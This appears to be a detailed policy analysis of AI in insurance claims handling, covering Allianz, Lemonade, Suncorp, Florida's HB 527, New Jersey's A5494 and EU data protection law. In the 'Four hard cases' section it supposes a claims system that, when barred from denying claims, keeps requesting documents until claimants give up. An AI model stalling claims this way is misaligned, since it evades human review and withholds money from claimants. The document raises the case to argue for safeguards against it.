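Food spoilage meets most of the six conditions. The sums are small, the claim depends on only a few facts, and standard home contents insurance typically covers the loss. The weather check is especially useful because the data does not come from Laura. But a storm in Adelaide does not prove that her street lost power, so an outage log from the electricity company would be better evidence. Allianz also does not describe any outside check on what was in the refrigerator, so the amount presumably depends on Laura's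 own account, which an insurer can reasonably accept for AUD 250.

The published accounts give less detail about accuracy. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (March 2026), managers use dashboards that compare the AI's output with actual claim outcomes to catch deviations early. This is the right kind of measurement, but Allianz gives no results.

Allianz's figure of AUD 500 may describe how large these claims usually are, rather than how much the system is allowed to handle. The company called AUD 500 a "threshold" for these claims in November 2025, but in March 2026 it wrote that the maximum payout requested is AUD 500 in 95% of cases. It does not explain what happens to the other 5%.

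### Does a person approve every Nemo payment?

The two accounts also differ on the role of people. In the November 2025 account, a person makes the payment decision on each claim, and Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services, said, "By design, payout decisions are never automated." In the March 2026 account, Nemo escalates potential rejections to experienced claims handlers. That account does not mention anyone approving the other claims, so a reader could conclude that Nemo had begun to pay them by itself.

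There is little evidence for such a change. Allianz did not announce one, and the company could send possible rejections to its most experienced staff while other employees approve the payments. Allianz's *Top questions and answers on responsible use of AI* (2026), also from March, describes the company's German pet insurance as having "fully automated claims processing", but about Nemo it says only that the seven agents speed up claims. It also describes employees as the final decision-makers, but this does not settle the question, because Allianz applies that description to all its AI, including the pet claims it pays automatically.

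In April, Allianz Australia (2026) announced that Nemo had won an innovation award. The company described it as "piloted in Australia" with the potential to cut processing times by around 80%, but did not say who approves payments. The only direct statement about this is from November 2025. On that evidence, Nemo prepares decisions for people and does not do straight-through processing. It may have changed since, but the later accounts do not establish that.

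Nemo still suggests how much time an insurer can save while a person approves every payment. Allianz reported the 80% reduction in the same November account that described the human decision. It later said that claims under AUD 500 had gone from taking about seven days to less than one. The agents need less than five minutes, so most of the remaining time is presumably spent waiting for a reviewer or for the money to arrive. Removing the reviewer might cut the remaining hours to minutes, but that would matter much less to a household than the days already saved.

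The better argument for removing human review is the volume of claims. After a large storm, a small team may have to approve thousands of nearly identical summaries, and automation bias could lead them to approve most with little scrutiny. If so, the insurer is paying for reviews that catch few mistakes, and the reviewers would be more useful inspecting damaged houses.

### Veterinary bills in Germany

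Allianz settles some of its German pet insurance claims with no person involved. Fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of these pet claims in 2025. A customer uploads an invoice, and software extracts the text. AI models then check important fields, such as the invoice date and policy number, against the policy data. If the system is uncertain, the claim goes to a person. Allianz pays simple claims within a few hours.

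Allianz tells customers in its privacy notices when it may handle a claim fully automatically. Customers can always reach a person, and a person takes over if there is a complaint. Staff also regularly check samples of the system's work. These checks are probably the most important safeguard against underpayments, since they do not depend on a customer noticing the mistake.

The 49.7% is a share of claims, not of money. If the automated claims are mostly small everyday bills, as Allianz's description suggests, they account for less than half of what it pays out. Allianz gives no error rate for the system, so an outsider cannot tell whether 49.7% is too high, too low or about right. It also gives no value limit and does not say how many of the automated claims it paid in full, reduced or refused, though its reference to "automatic payout" suggests that most were paid.

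A claim for a veterinary bill is also harder to assess than one for a refrigerator full of spoiled food. Correct dates and policy numbers show that the invoice belongs to a customer with an active policy, but not that the policy covers the treatment. Lemonade's basic pet policy, for example, covers tests such as X-rays and blood work, but vaccines and annual exams require an optional wellness package, and physical therapy and hydrotherapy require another add-on.

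Suppose a dog owner with only the basic policy and the wellness package submits an invoice for a $120 X-ray, a $40 vaccine and $60 of hydrotherapy. The system has to read three lines, match each to the right part of the policy and work out that $160 is eligible before any deductible. The owner loses $40 if it overlooks the vaccine, and Lemonade loses $60 if it treats the hydrotherapy as covered. The claim totals only $220 but involves more decisions than Laura's. A real invoice may have more lines and use abbreviations, and the insurer may need the animal's medical history to decide whether an illness began before the policy did.

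### How much Lemonade automates

Lemonade's *Form 10-K*, its annual filing with the US securities regulator, reports that at the end of 2025 the company's claims chatbot, AI Jim, took the first notice of loss without human intervention 96% of the time. It also reports that roughly 55% of claims were automated, with instant or near-instant processing from start to finish. Only the second figure is relevant to straight-through processing. In the other claims that AI Jim received, the bot collected the customer's report and a person took over.

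The routing works much like the rule in the previous section. AI Jim hands over claims that it has no authority to settle or that raise concerns. It assigns each one to a human expert based on specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule. The expert sees the claim in an internal system that shows next steps, alerts about suspicious activity and, where possible, a determination of coverage. Software therefore also influences many of the remaining 45% of claims.

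The filing does not break down the 55% by line of insurance or by payments and denials. Pet claims probably account for a large part of it. Pet insurance is Lemonade's biggest line, with $439 million of its $1.24 billion in annualized premiums, and the company says pet customers file claims more often than its other customers.

Cost is a strong incentive to automate these claims. Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025* reports that the average cost of handling a pet claim fell from $44 in 2021 to $14 in 2025, which the company attributes partly to AI. Adding a $50 human review, the price assumed in the earlier calculations, would more than quadruple the 2025 cost. But a lower handling cost does not show that the payments are right, because a system could also cut costs by skipping lines on invoices.

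### What Illinois examiners found

State examiners did check whether Lemonade's payments from an earlier period were right. The Illinois Department of Insurance's *Market Conduct Examination* (2025) covers January 2021 to September 2022, and the department closed the case in July 2025. The examiners drew random samples of home, car and pet claims, sampling paid claims separately from those closed without payment.

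In the most serious result for automatic payment, the examiners found that Lemonade had not thoroughly investigated 35 of the 109 paid pet claims, or 32.1%. As a result, it had paid the wrong amount, failed to address every item on the customer's invoice, or both. The department does not separate these outcomes or give dollar amounts, so 32.1% is the rate of inadequate investigation and not necessarily of wrong payments.

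Customers would also have had trouble spotting the mistakes. In 23 files (21.1%), Lemonade gave an inaccurate reason for a partial denial or sent an approval email that misidentified the item, the amount claimed, or the amount paid.

The sample of 109 claims was 0.8% of the paid pet claims, which implies a total of about 13,600. If the sample's rate held across all of them, Lemonade inadequately investigated around 4,400 claims, though with a sample this size the plausible range is about 3,300 to 5,600.

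The department's claims findings do not mention AI or software, although elsewhere in the report it attributes other errors to software bugs. One bug applied the wrong roof age to renters' policies, and another miscalculated the effect of driving data on car premiums. The lack of a similar explanation for the pet claims could mean that employees made the mistakes, or that the examiners recorded what was wrong with each file without tracing the cause.

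The pattern of errors does not show whether automation caused them either. Among paid home claims, the examiners found late payments in 11 of 107 files and failures to apply reasonable investigation and settlement standards in ten. They listed no late payments in the pet sample. A poor automated system would probably handle claims quickly but carelessly, but hurried employees could do the same. The report also gives no separate error rate for pet claims that people handled, so readers cannot tell from it whether automation increased or reduced errors.

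The examination shows that veterinary bills can be routine without being simple. About a third of these claims went wrong, whoever or whatever handled them, and the errors included missed invoice items. That is a good reason to doubt that an insurer can add "pet claims" to its list of permitted types as a single category.

### What the complaint figures missed

Lemonade has cited its low complaint rate as evidence that its automation works. In a post comparing itself with older insurers, it argued that complaints would rise if its lower claims costs meant worse service. It pointed to Texas, where it has far fewer complaints per policy than the largest insurers.

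The Illinois figures provide a test of that reasoning. During the 21 months of the examination, Lemonade recorded 56 complaints directly from pet insurance customers, and the department received 14 about home, car and pet insurance together. Even if all 70 came from people whose pet claims Lemonade had inadequately investigated, they would represent only about one in 60 of the estimated 4,400.

This comparison is rough. Customers whom Lemonade overpaid had no reason to complain, and some of the missed invoice items may not have changed the payment. The examiners also found inaccuracies in the records of 25 of the 56 pet complaints, so the company's complaint log may be incomplete. But the gap is so large that a low complaint rate would have been a very poor guide to how well Lemonade handled these claims.

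Illinois requires insurers that pay less than the customer claimed to include a notice about the Department of Insurance, where the customer can complain. The examiners also cited Lemonade for omitting this notice in nine paid pet files under one finding and 22 under another. Customers who don't get the notice are less likely to report underpayments to the regulator, which may make the insurer's complaint rate look better.

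### Lemonade's response and the later evidence

According to the Illinois closing letter, Lemonade sent the department proof of compliance, and the department closed its file on that basis. The letter does not describe what the company changed in its handling of pet claims.

The Pennsylvania examination covers a later year, 2023, and its claims results are much better. The examiners found violations in one of 40 homeowners' claims, two of 75 renters' claims and none of 23 condominium claims. In all three claims with violations, Lemonade had failed to send a letter explaining why the investigation was taking so long. The company agreed to pay $70,000 to settle all the violations in the report, most of which concerned premiums rather than claims.

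In its written response, Lemonade said it addressed the missing letters in December 2023 by introducing an automated workflow that gives the claims representative a task six days before each letter is due. It also reorganized its compliance department in early 2025. One team now tests new software releases and checks that earlier corrections still work, which is a sensible response to the kind of error that affected thousands of premiums.

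The Pennsylvania results are reassuring about property claims in that state, but they do not prove that Lemonade had fixed the problem in Illinois. The examiners did not review any pet claims, and they do not report how many of the claims in their samples Lemonade had settled automatically. The accuracy of Lemonade's automated pet payments today is still unknown, since its process has probably changed a great deal while the handling cost per claim has fallen by more than half since 2022.

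### A narrower rule for veterinary bills

An insurer can begin automating veterinary claims with invoices on which the system can read every line, match it to a treatment that the policy clearly covers, and propose payment in full after the deductible and any fixed share that the customer pays. An invoice with an unexplained abbreviation or a possible earlier illness would go to a person, as would any invoice from which the system proposes removing an item. Removing an item is a partial denial, and a later section explains why people should make those decisions.

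In the Illinois sample, Lemonade paid less than the customer had claimed in at least 22 of the 109 paid files. Some of the differences may have come from deductibles, but under this rule a person would have had to look at any that came from a refusal to cover an item.

The insurer should also measure accuracy by invoice, not by line. If a system handles 98% of lines correctly and its errors are independent, it gets every line right on only about 85% of eight-line invoices. It may do far better on a one-line bill for a blood test. The insurer could start with those bills, have people check a random selection of the payments, and let the system pay longer invoices only when there is evidence that it handles them equally well.

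## Why denials and reduced payments go to a person

Under the rule suggested above for veterinary bills, the system may pay a $220 invoice in full, but it may not remove a $40 vaccine from it. The same rule can apply to every type of claim, so that the system may pay but only a person may refuse or reduce a payment. A value limit caps how much the system can pay out by mistake, while this rule prevents it from withholding any amount from a claimant.

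Allianz already sends Nemo's potential rejections to experienced claims handlers, and the Australian insurer Suncorp also has people review rejections. Several US states, including Georgia, have enacted similar rules for health insurance, according to *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* from Becker's. Legislators in Florida and New Jersey have tried to extend such rules to other kinds of insurance.

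### Why the direction of a decision matters

A wrongful denial can harm the claimant by far more than the sum at stake, as assumed in the cost calculation above. The insurer's legal duties also depend on whether it pays or refuses. An insurer judges claims against itself and keeps the money it refuses to pay, so US courts require it to act in good faith toward its customers. In *Egan v. Mutual of Omaha* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that an insurer cannot deny a claim in good faith without investigating thoroughly, which includes looking for facts that would support the claim. In many states, a customer can recover more than the policy amount if the insurer breaches this duty. Paying a small claim after a quick look does not wrong the customer in this way.

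A high confidence score does not meet this duty, because it reflects only the evidence already in the file. In the invented claim with dark stains on the skirting board, the system was 96% confident that the hose had leaked for months. An adjuster might ask the plumber how the hose had failed, or the owners whether the stains were there when they bought the house. An AI agent could ask those questions too, but the insurer still needs a person to decide whether the investigation went far enough and to answer for that decision in a complaint or in court.

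Claimants also need a reason they can contest. They can dispute a statement such as "The policy excludes gradual leaks, and the plumber found corrosion around the fitting", but not a 96% score. A language model can write a convincing letter, but the reasons in it may not be what produced the score. A person who makes the decision can at least check that the letter gives the actual reasons for it.

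### What the rule costs

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and the system proposes denying or reducing payment on 100 of them. At 15 minutes each, reviewing those 100 takes 25 hours, a full day's work for more than three adjusters. Most of these claimants will get the decision the system proposed, but they will get it later.

The rule also favors paying doubtful claims. A busy adjuster can close a file more quickly by paying the claim than by investigating it and writing a denial letter. Customers may learn that small, padded claims tend to get paid.

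Whether the rule is worth these costs depends mostly on how much harm a wrongful denial does. Suppose each of the 100 proposed denials is for $1,000, and five are wrong. Reviewers reverse three of the five, but they also mistakenly pay three claims that the system was right to refuse. At $50 a review, the insurer spends $5,000 on reviewers and $3,000 on claims it didn't owe. That $8,000 prevents three wrongful denials, so review is worthwhile if each would do more than about $2,700 of harm, or 2.7 times the sum refused. Review is clearly worthwhile if the harm is ten times the sum refused, as in the earlier calculation, but not if the harm only equals that sum.

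If the system recommends removing a $20 item from an invoice, paying the $20 costs less than a $50 review, even if the system is right. The insurer can therefore let the system pay such small items and have people check a random sample for padding. No claimant's payment is reduced without a person's decision.

### Florida's HB 527

The most detailed version of the rule for general insurance is Florida's HB 527, which did not become law. Representative Hillary Cassel filed it in November 2025, after a similar Senate bill had died in committee that June (Florida Senate, *CS/SB 794*, 2025). The House passed HB 527 108–0 on March 5, 2026, but it died in the Senate Rules Committee on March 13 (Florida Senate, *CS/CS/HB 527*, 2026). Its Senate companion died in another committee the same day.

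The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), as passed, covers workers' compensation carriers, insurers and health maintenance organizations. It allows AI to help process claims and to recommend denials, but a "qualified human professional" must make every decision to deny all or part of a claim or to reduce a payment.

A qualified human professional is anyone who has authority under the Florida Insurance Code to adjust or deny claims and may use that authority on the claim in question. A trainee with authority only up to $1,000 presumably could not deny a $50,000 claim. The definition does not require experience with the AI system or, for health claims, medical training.

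If AI assisted with the claim, the professional must do three things before denying it or reducing the payment:

1. Analyze the facts and the policy terms independently of the AI.
2. Review the accuracy of the AI's output.
3. Determine that the policy does not require the payment, or requires a smaller one.

The bill does not define "independently". An adjuster who reads only an AI-written summary has surely not met the standard, because the summary may omit a fact that matters. The adjuster needs the invoice, the photographs and the policy itself. It is less clear whether the adjuster must reach a view before seeing the AI's recommendation. Doing so would reduce automation bias, but the bill does not require it.

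The duty would also apply widely. It begins whenever AI "assists in processing a claim", which would seem to include software that only extracts figures from an invoice. If an independent analysis takes half an hour, reviewing 100 proposed denials takes 50 hours. Skimming each for two minutes takes just over three hours, so an insurer would have a strong incentive to settle for skimming. A later section covers whether reviewers do the full analysis in practice.

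The insurer would have to record who made the decision, the date and time, and the basis for it, including any information the AI provided. These records would not show how long the person spent on the file, but an examiner who found 40 denials by one adjuster within an hour would have good reason to ask questions.

The bill would require a denial letter to include contact details and an identifier for the person who decided. The Florida House of Representatives' staff analysis, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), says that a committee replaced the person's name with the identifier. The letter would also have to affirm that AI was not the sole basis for the decision. Claimants would learn very little from that sentence, since every lawful denial letter would contain it. The bill does not require the letter to disclose what the AI recommended, which would be more useful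 to someone deciding whether to appeal.

The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a group of state legislators, based a draft model law on the earlier Florida legislation, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*. The draft, *Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires a person to analyze a claim independently before determining whether to "adjust or deny" it. In insurance, adjusting a claim can simply mean settling it. On that reading, a person would have to analyze every claim before it is paid, which would end straight-through processing. HB 527 avoids this problem by referring to reducing or denying a claim.

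### Is existing law enough?

Three insurance trade groups opposed HB 527 at a House hearing in December 2025, citing concerns that the bill could slow claims and that state law already covered fair claims handling (Saunders, 2025, *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal*). The InsurTech Coalition similarly argued that NCOIL's draft duplicates existing protections (*Opposition to the Proposed "Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Artificial Intelligence"*, 2025).

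The groups are right that existing law applies to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026), a brief for NAIC, takes the same position. In Florida, an insurer commits an unfair practice if it denies claims without a reasonable investigation, or fails to explain denials promptly in writing, often enough to indicate a general business practice. An insurer whose faulty software denied thousands of claims could violate those provisions even though they don't mention AI.

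Existing law does not specify who must investigate. An insurer could argue that its software had investigated reasonably, and the regulator might struggle to prove otherwise if the file contained only a score. HB 527 would be easier to enforce because an examiner could start by asking which person made the decision and what they had looked at.

Cassel defended the bill by arguing that nobody should lose a claim based on automated output alone. Senator Jennifer Bradley, who sponsored the Senate versions, accepted that AI can improve accuracy in some cases. But she argued that people must oversee it because it can also be inaccurate and biased, according to WUSF's *Florida Senate looks into AI's influence on insurance decisions* (2025).

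Florida's insurance commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, made a more modest proposal. Saunders reports that he wanted insurers to disclose their use of AI, regulators to be able to audit it, and each company to have a person who understands the system. Audits are better at finding a fault that affects thousands of claims, while an adjuster is better placed to notice an unusual fact in one of them. An insurer needs both checks, and Yaworsky's proposal would not guarantee review by an adjuster.

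Neither side has produced good evidence on delay. House staff called the bill's cost to the private sector indeterminate.

### New Jersey's A5494

New Jersey's A5494 would prohibit insurers from using AI to make the final decision to deny a homeowner, auto or flood claim, though AI could still help with the claim. The maximum penalty would be $5,000 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*). The bill is narrower than HB 527, which also covers health and workers' compensation claims and expressly includes reduced payments. If A5494 applies only to denials, an insurer could comply while letting AI make the final decision to pay claimants less than they are owed.

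The New Jersey Assembly's science and technology committee advanced a bill on AI in insurance claims, apparently A5494, on November 16, 2026, according to *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions* (Brodner, 2026). Both houses must still pass the bill and the governor must sign it before it becomes law.

New Jersey's penalties could be much heavier than Florida's. Florida's HB 527 would have fined workers' compensation carriers up to $2,500 for each nonwillful violation, with a cap of $10,000 for all those arising from the same action. If one software fault counted as one action, a carrier that wrongly automated 1,000 denials would pay at most $10 for each. At New Jersey's maximum, the same denials could cost $5 million. For other insurers, HB 527 relied on the Insurance Code's general penalties.

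Other states may eventually act together. According to Colorado's insurance commissioner, Michael Conway, the NAIC still had no model law on AI in August 2026, though half the states had adopted its AI bulletin (quoted in S&P Global, 2026). Conway argued that if state insurance regulators did not write a model law, somebody else would fill the gap.

### Solely automated decisions in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a broader rule in Article 22, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing to pay a large insurance claim almost certainly has such an effect, but it is less clear whether a $40 reduction does.

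Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes them, or when the person explicitly consents. If the insurer relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the customer obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter if the decision uses health data, as decisions on many injury claims do.

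Article 22 does not always prevent an insurer from denying a claim automatically. An insurer could argue that automation is necessary to perform the policy and offer a human review afterwards. The argument is weak if adjusters could easily have decided the claim themselves. Even if it succeeds, a review on request helps only customers who ask for one. HB 527 would have required a person to decide before the insurer denied the claim, whether or not the customer complained.

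The article does not distinguish between paying and refusing a claim, but German law does. Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act gives an insurer a clear legal basis for deciding a claim automatically if it grants the customer's request, for example by paying a vet's bill in full. Apart from a special provision for medical fee schedules, an insurer that wants to refuse automatically has to rely on the contract or on consent.

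In 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even when a person formally decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender, which then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. Under that reading, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender might not be able to explain the score and the agency would not have to.

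For insurers, the most obvious parallel is a fraud score from an outside vendor. If adjusters refuse nearly every claim with a high score, the vendor may be making automated decisions under Article 22, even though an adjuster signs each letter. The case involved two companies, so it does not directly settle whether the same applies when an insurer uses its own score. But European data protection authorities have long held that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An adjuster who only clicks "confirm" would not meet that standard.

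### Claims handling under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. In private insurance, the only high-risk uses it lists are risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Claims handling is not listed, so software that recommends refusing a burst-hose claim is not high-risk under that entry.

The list also covers AI used by public authorities, or on their behalf, to decide whether people qualify for essential public benefits, including healthcare. AI that decides some claims under public health schemes could therefore be high-risk, even when AI that decides similar claims for a private insurer is not.

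The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions applies only to systems on the high-risk list, so most private claimants cannot use it. They can still rely on the GDPR, which entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of decisions covered by Article 22. EIOPA said in a 2025 opinion that existing insurance law applies to AI systems outside the high-risk category.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

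In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Before Trump signed it, Cassel argued that such an order would not block HB 527 because a federal statute already leaves insurance regulation to the states.

Under that statute, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, federal law does not override state insurance law unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance, as set out in NCOIL's *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026). The Supreme Court held in *US Department of the Treasury v. Fabe* (1993) that performing an insurance contract is part of the business of insurance. An insurer performs the contract by paying claims, so a state law about who may deny claims should qualify for this protection.

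Congress could remove the protection by naming insurance in a new statute. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill to stop states from regulating AI development (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026, *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*). Claims laws regulate how insurers use AI, so a ban limited to development might not affect them. Later that month, *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Congress had stalled while states continued to pass laws.

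The dispute was still active in November, when the legislators behind Colorado's and California's AI laws were taking their efforts to Washington, according to Claims Journal's *Two Architects of Key State AI Laws Come to Washington* (2026). For now, a state rule about claims denials is safer from federal override than a general state AI law.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a homeowner with a $1,000 deductible claims $800 for a damaged floor. The policy would pay nothing no matter who reviewed the claim. HB 527 would probably still have required a person to decide, because telling the owner that the policy pays nothing is a denial.

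That seems wasteful if the $800 is the owner's own figure. The insurer can instead have the system show the calculation and ask whether the owner has left anything out, such as the cost of drying the room. The owner can then add the cost, withdraw the claim or ask for an adjuster. But if the owner claims $1,600 and the photo software prices the same floor at $950, the owner would lose $600 because of a disagreement about the price, and a person needs to make that decision.

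If the invoice numbers on two claims match exactly, the system can attach the second copy to the existing claim and tell the customer how to object, since refusing to pay the same invoice twice harms nobody. A near match should go to a person because it may be a separate claim. For example, two puppies may get the same vaccine from the same vet on the same day.

The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/HB 527* (2026) covered "algorithms" as well as AI, but the later version, which passed, omitted the word. Under that version, an adjuster might not have had to perform the independent analysis when a fixed matching rule identified the duplicate. A person would still have had to make any denial, because that requirement applied whether or not the insurer used AI.

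An insurer's system can label a reduced payment an approval. If the owners of the flooded kitchen ask for the $3,000 replacement-cost payment and are told their claim is "approved" for $1,800, the system has proposed a $1,200 reduction. The routing rule must therefore ignore the label and compare the payment with what the owners claimed, less the deductible. The insurer can pay the $1,800 immediately and have an adjuster decide on the other $1,200, as long as accepting the first payment does not require the owners to give up the rest. This avoids most of the delay that human review causes.

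The comparison is impossible if the owners never named a figure. They may only send photographs and wait for the insurer to price the damage, and then a low estimate doesn't appear to reduce anything. HB 527 does not define a reduced payment, so it is unclear whether such an estimate would have counted as one. The safest approach is to require an invoice or a contractor's estimate before the system may settle the claim.

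Finally, a system that is not allowed to deny claims can still leave them pending. It might ask for another photograph, then a receipt, then a clearer photograph, until the claimant gives up. The insurer then pays nothing without making an adverse decision, so HB 527's requirements for a human decision and a denial letter would not apply. Legal deadlines only partly prevent this. Florida generally gives property insurers 60 days to pay or deny a claim, but Texas's 15-business-day deadline for a decision starts only when the insurer has the information it needs.

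An insurer can close this gap by sending a claim to an adjuster when the system is about to request documents a second time, or when the claim has been open for a set number of days. It should also count the claims that customers abandon after a request for documents, and have people contact a random sample of those customers to find out whether the insurer owed them money.

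## High-value claims and claims with unclear coverage or facts

Under the rule in the previous section, a person makes every refusal. Some payments also need a person, either because the sum is material, meaning large enough that a mistake would matter, or because the insurer does not yet know what it owes.

### Payment authority

An insurer gives each adjuster a payment authority, the largest amount the adjuster may pay without approval. In a hypothetical example, a trainee might have authority up to $5,000, an experienced adjuster up to $50,000 and a manager up to $250,000. Adjusters can investigate a claim above their limit, but someone more senior has to approve the payment. Insurers often have separate limits for the reserve, the money they set aside for what a claim may eventually cost.

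Insurers rarely publish limits on how much their staff or software may pay on a claim. Allianz describes in some detail its Insurance Copilot, an AI tool that helps adjusters with car and property claims. It says that a claims handler makes the final decision on coverage and payouts, but not how much each handler may pay. Insurers have some reason to keep the limits secret, since dishonest claimants could keep their claims just below a known limit. But secrecy prevents outsiders from comparing what an insurer lets its software pay with what it lets a trainee pay. US law, by contrast, sets a public limit for federal agencies, which need the Attorney General's approval to settle an injury or damage claim for more than $25,000, unless the Attorney General has delegated more authority to them.

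A system's limit should probably start below a trainee's, because a supervisor who reads the trainee's files will notice a repeated mistake after a few claims.

### The final cost and the first invoice

The first invoice can be a small part of a claim's final cost. Suppose a contractor charges $900 to dry out a kitchen after a leak. In the insurer's past claims of this kind, 80% cost nothing more, 15% needed a new floor for another $4,000, and 5% led to mold repairs for another $20,000. The expected final cost is $900 + $600 + $1,000 = $2,500. A system with a $1,500 limit on automatic payments would pay the invoice if it used only the invoice amount, but would refer the claim to a human reviewer if it used the forecast.

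Paying $900 generally doesn't commit the insurer to paying for mold, but an adjuster who sees the kitchen in the first week may be able to prevent the mold, and can examine the broken pipe before a plumber throws it away. If the insurer clearly owes the $900, it can pay that immediately and still send the open claim to an adjuster.

A claim can have a low average loss but still carry a small chance of a very large one. An insurer could therefore add a second test, such as referring a claim for human review if it has more than a 2% chance of a loss above $10,000.

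### Adding linked claims together

The system should add up all claims from the same event before it applies the $1,500 limit. For example, the owners of a flooded house might claim $1,200 for the kitchen floor on Monday and $1,300 for the hall carpet on Tuesday. Each claim is below the limit, but together they come to $2,500.

Linking the claims can also increase what the insurer owes. With a $1,000 deductible on each loss, the system would pay $200 for the floor and $300 for the carpet if it treated them as separate losses. If one leak caused both, the owners pay the deductible only once and the insurer owes $1,500, so the system would have underpaid them by $1,000.

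The insurer should also keep running totals for each policy and each contractor, for example over a year. A third burst hose in the same house may be a separate loss, but it suggests a plumbing problem that someone should look at. Two invoices for $1,450 each from one contractor may be legitimate, or the contractor may have split a larger bill to stay under the limit.

When many customers make small claims after the same storm, a person should check the facts the claims share instead of reading every claim, even if the combined total is large. For example, if 4,000 households each claim AUD 250 for spoiled food, for a total of AUD 1 million, the reviewer should check facts such as which streets lost power and for how long.

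### Three kinds of ambiguity

A small claim can still be hard to decide, for three quite different reasons.

When a policy's wording is unclear, everyone may agree on what happened but disagree about whether the policy covers it. More evidence of the loss, such as photographs, will not resolve that disagreement, so the claim should go to a coverage specialist or a lawyer.

Sometimes the policy is clear, but the insurer does not know what caused the damage. A plumber or an engineer can often find out by inspecting it.

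Conflicting evidence means that the sources disagree, as when the owner reports a leak on Tuesday and the repair invoice bears Monday's date. Often someone has made a typing error, and a phone call will settle it. (A later section covers inconsistencies that suggest fraud.)

A confidence score of 60% could result from any of these problems or from a blurred photograph. The system should record the reason for the uncertainty so that the routing rule can send the claim to someone who can resolve that problem.

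### Suncorp's flooded garage

Kranthi Nekkalapu, an AI executive at the Australian insurer Suncorp, gave an example of a loss whose cause is hard to determine at a conference in June 2026. A storm brings down a tree, which hits a retaining wall and damages a pipe beside it. Water from the pipe seeps into a garage and ruins the carpets and rugs. The cause could be the storm, the impact of the tree or the leaking water, according to iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process*.

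Suppose the owner's policy covers storms and falling trees but excludes leaks from outdoor pipes. The insurer pays for the rugs if the storm or the tree counts as the cause, and pays nothing if the pipe does. English courts look for the "proximate" cause, meaning the one most effective in producing the loss, which is not necessarily the last event before the damage. If a covered cause and an excluded one were about equally effective, the exclusion generally applies, and Australian courts have followed this approach. A California court would ask which cause was predominant, and the owner could win if it was the storm. Some US insurers try to avoid the question by writing policies that exclude a loss whenever an excluded cause contributed to it.

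The answer also depends on facts that may not be in the file. If the pipe had been leaking for months, the storm may have caused little of the damage to the rugs. If rain also came in under the garage door, the storm caused some of the damage directly. An adjuster would need to inspect the pipe and ask when the owner last saw the carpet dry.

Suncorp planned to start using its first five AI claims agents that month. In its design, agents take and check the customer's report, classify and route the claim, check coverage, send out a repairer and calculate the settlement. Nekkalapu said Suncorp had not automated the whole process. The company was also working on "complex agents" to determine coverage, though iTnews could not tell whether these were the same as the design's coverage agents.

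Nekkalapu described a planned "human gate" for claims that an agent would reject, all of which "may have to go through a mandatory human review". This would protect the owner if the system blamed the pipe and proposed to pay nothing. It might not catch a wrong cause that led to a smaller payment, for example because the policy has a lower limit for tree damage, so the gate should also cover reductions.

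### What 99% accuracy would have to measure

Nekkalapu said Suncorp had built a workflow of agents that "can do all these jobs with 99 percent accuracy". The report of the talk omits what Suncorp measured, so the figure could mean several things.

If the 99% figure applies to each of five steps, errors add up, and all five may be right in only about 95% of claims. If it applies to final decisions on all home claims, and one claim in 100 depends on which of several competing causes led to the loss, a system could get every one of those claims wrong and still be 99% accurate.

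The accuracy figure also depends on who decided the right answers. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test built from invented claims, had two pairs of claims experts judge the same files independently. The experts in each pair agreed on about 91% of their individual judgments. A system that matched one expert 99% of the time on similar questions would therefore agree with that expert more often than a second expert does, which is plausible for simple claims but would be surprising for claims involving storms, trees and pipes.

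A convincing test would use a random sample of claims with competing causes. Experienced adjusters would decide each claim without seeing the system's answer. Suncorp would then report separately how often the system got the cause, the coverage decision and the amount right, and how often it wrongly denied a claim.

### Unclear wording counts against the insurer

Courts in the US and many other countries interpret unclear policy wording against the insurer, because the insurer wrote the policy and most customers could not negotiate it. Lawyers call this rule *contra proferentem*. If a term has two reasonable readings, the court adopts the one that favors coverage, even if the insurer's reading is slightly better. British and EU consumer law contain similar rules. Some US courts first look at other evidence of what the parties meant, and some do not apply the rule to large companies that negotiated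 their own policies.

A model's most probable reading can therefore lead to the wrong decision. If a model gives a 70% probability that an exclusion applies, a system that follows the likelier reading refuses the claim. But the insurer should pay if the other reading is reasonable. The system needs to check whether any reasonable reading covers the loss, rather than follow the most likely one.

The 30% does not settle that question either. A model may give some probability to a reading that no court would accept, or almost none to an unusual but reasonable one. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which models matched "flood" in an insurance contract more closely with "heavy rainfall" than with "burst pipe". That suggests which meaning is more typical, but a customer with a burst pipe would need to know whether the less typical one is reasonable.

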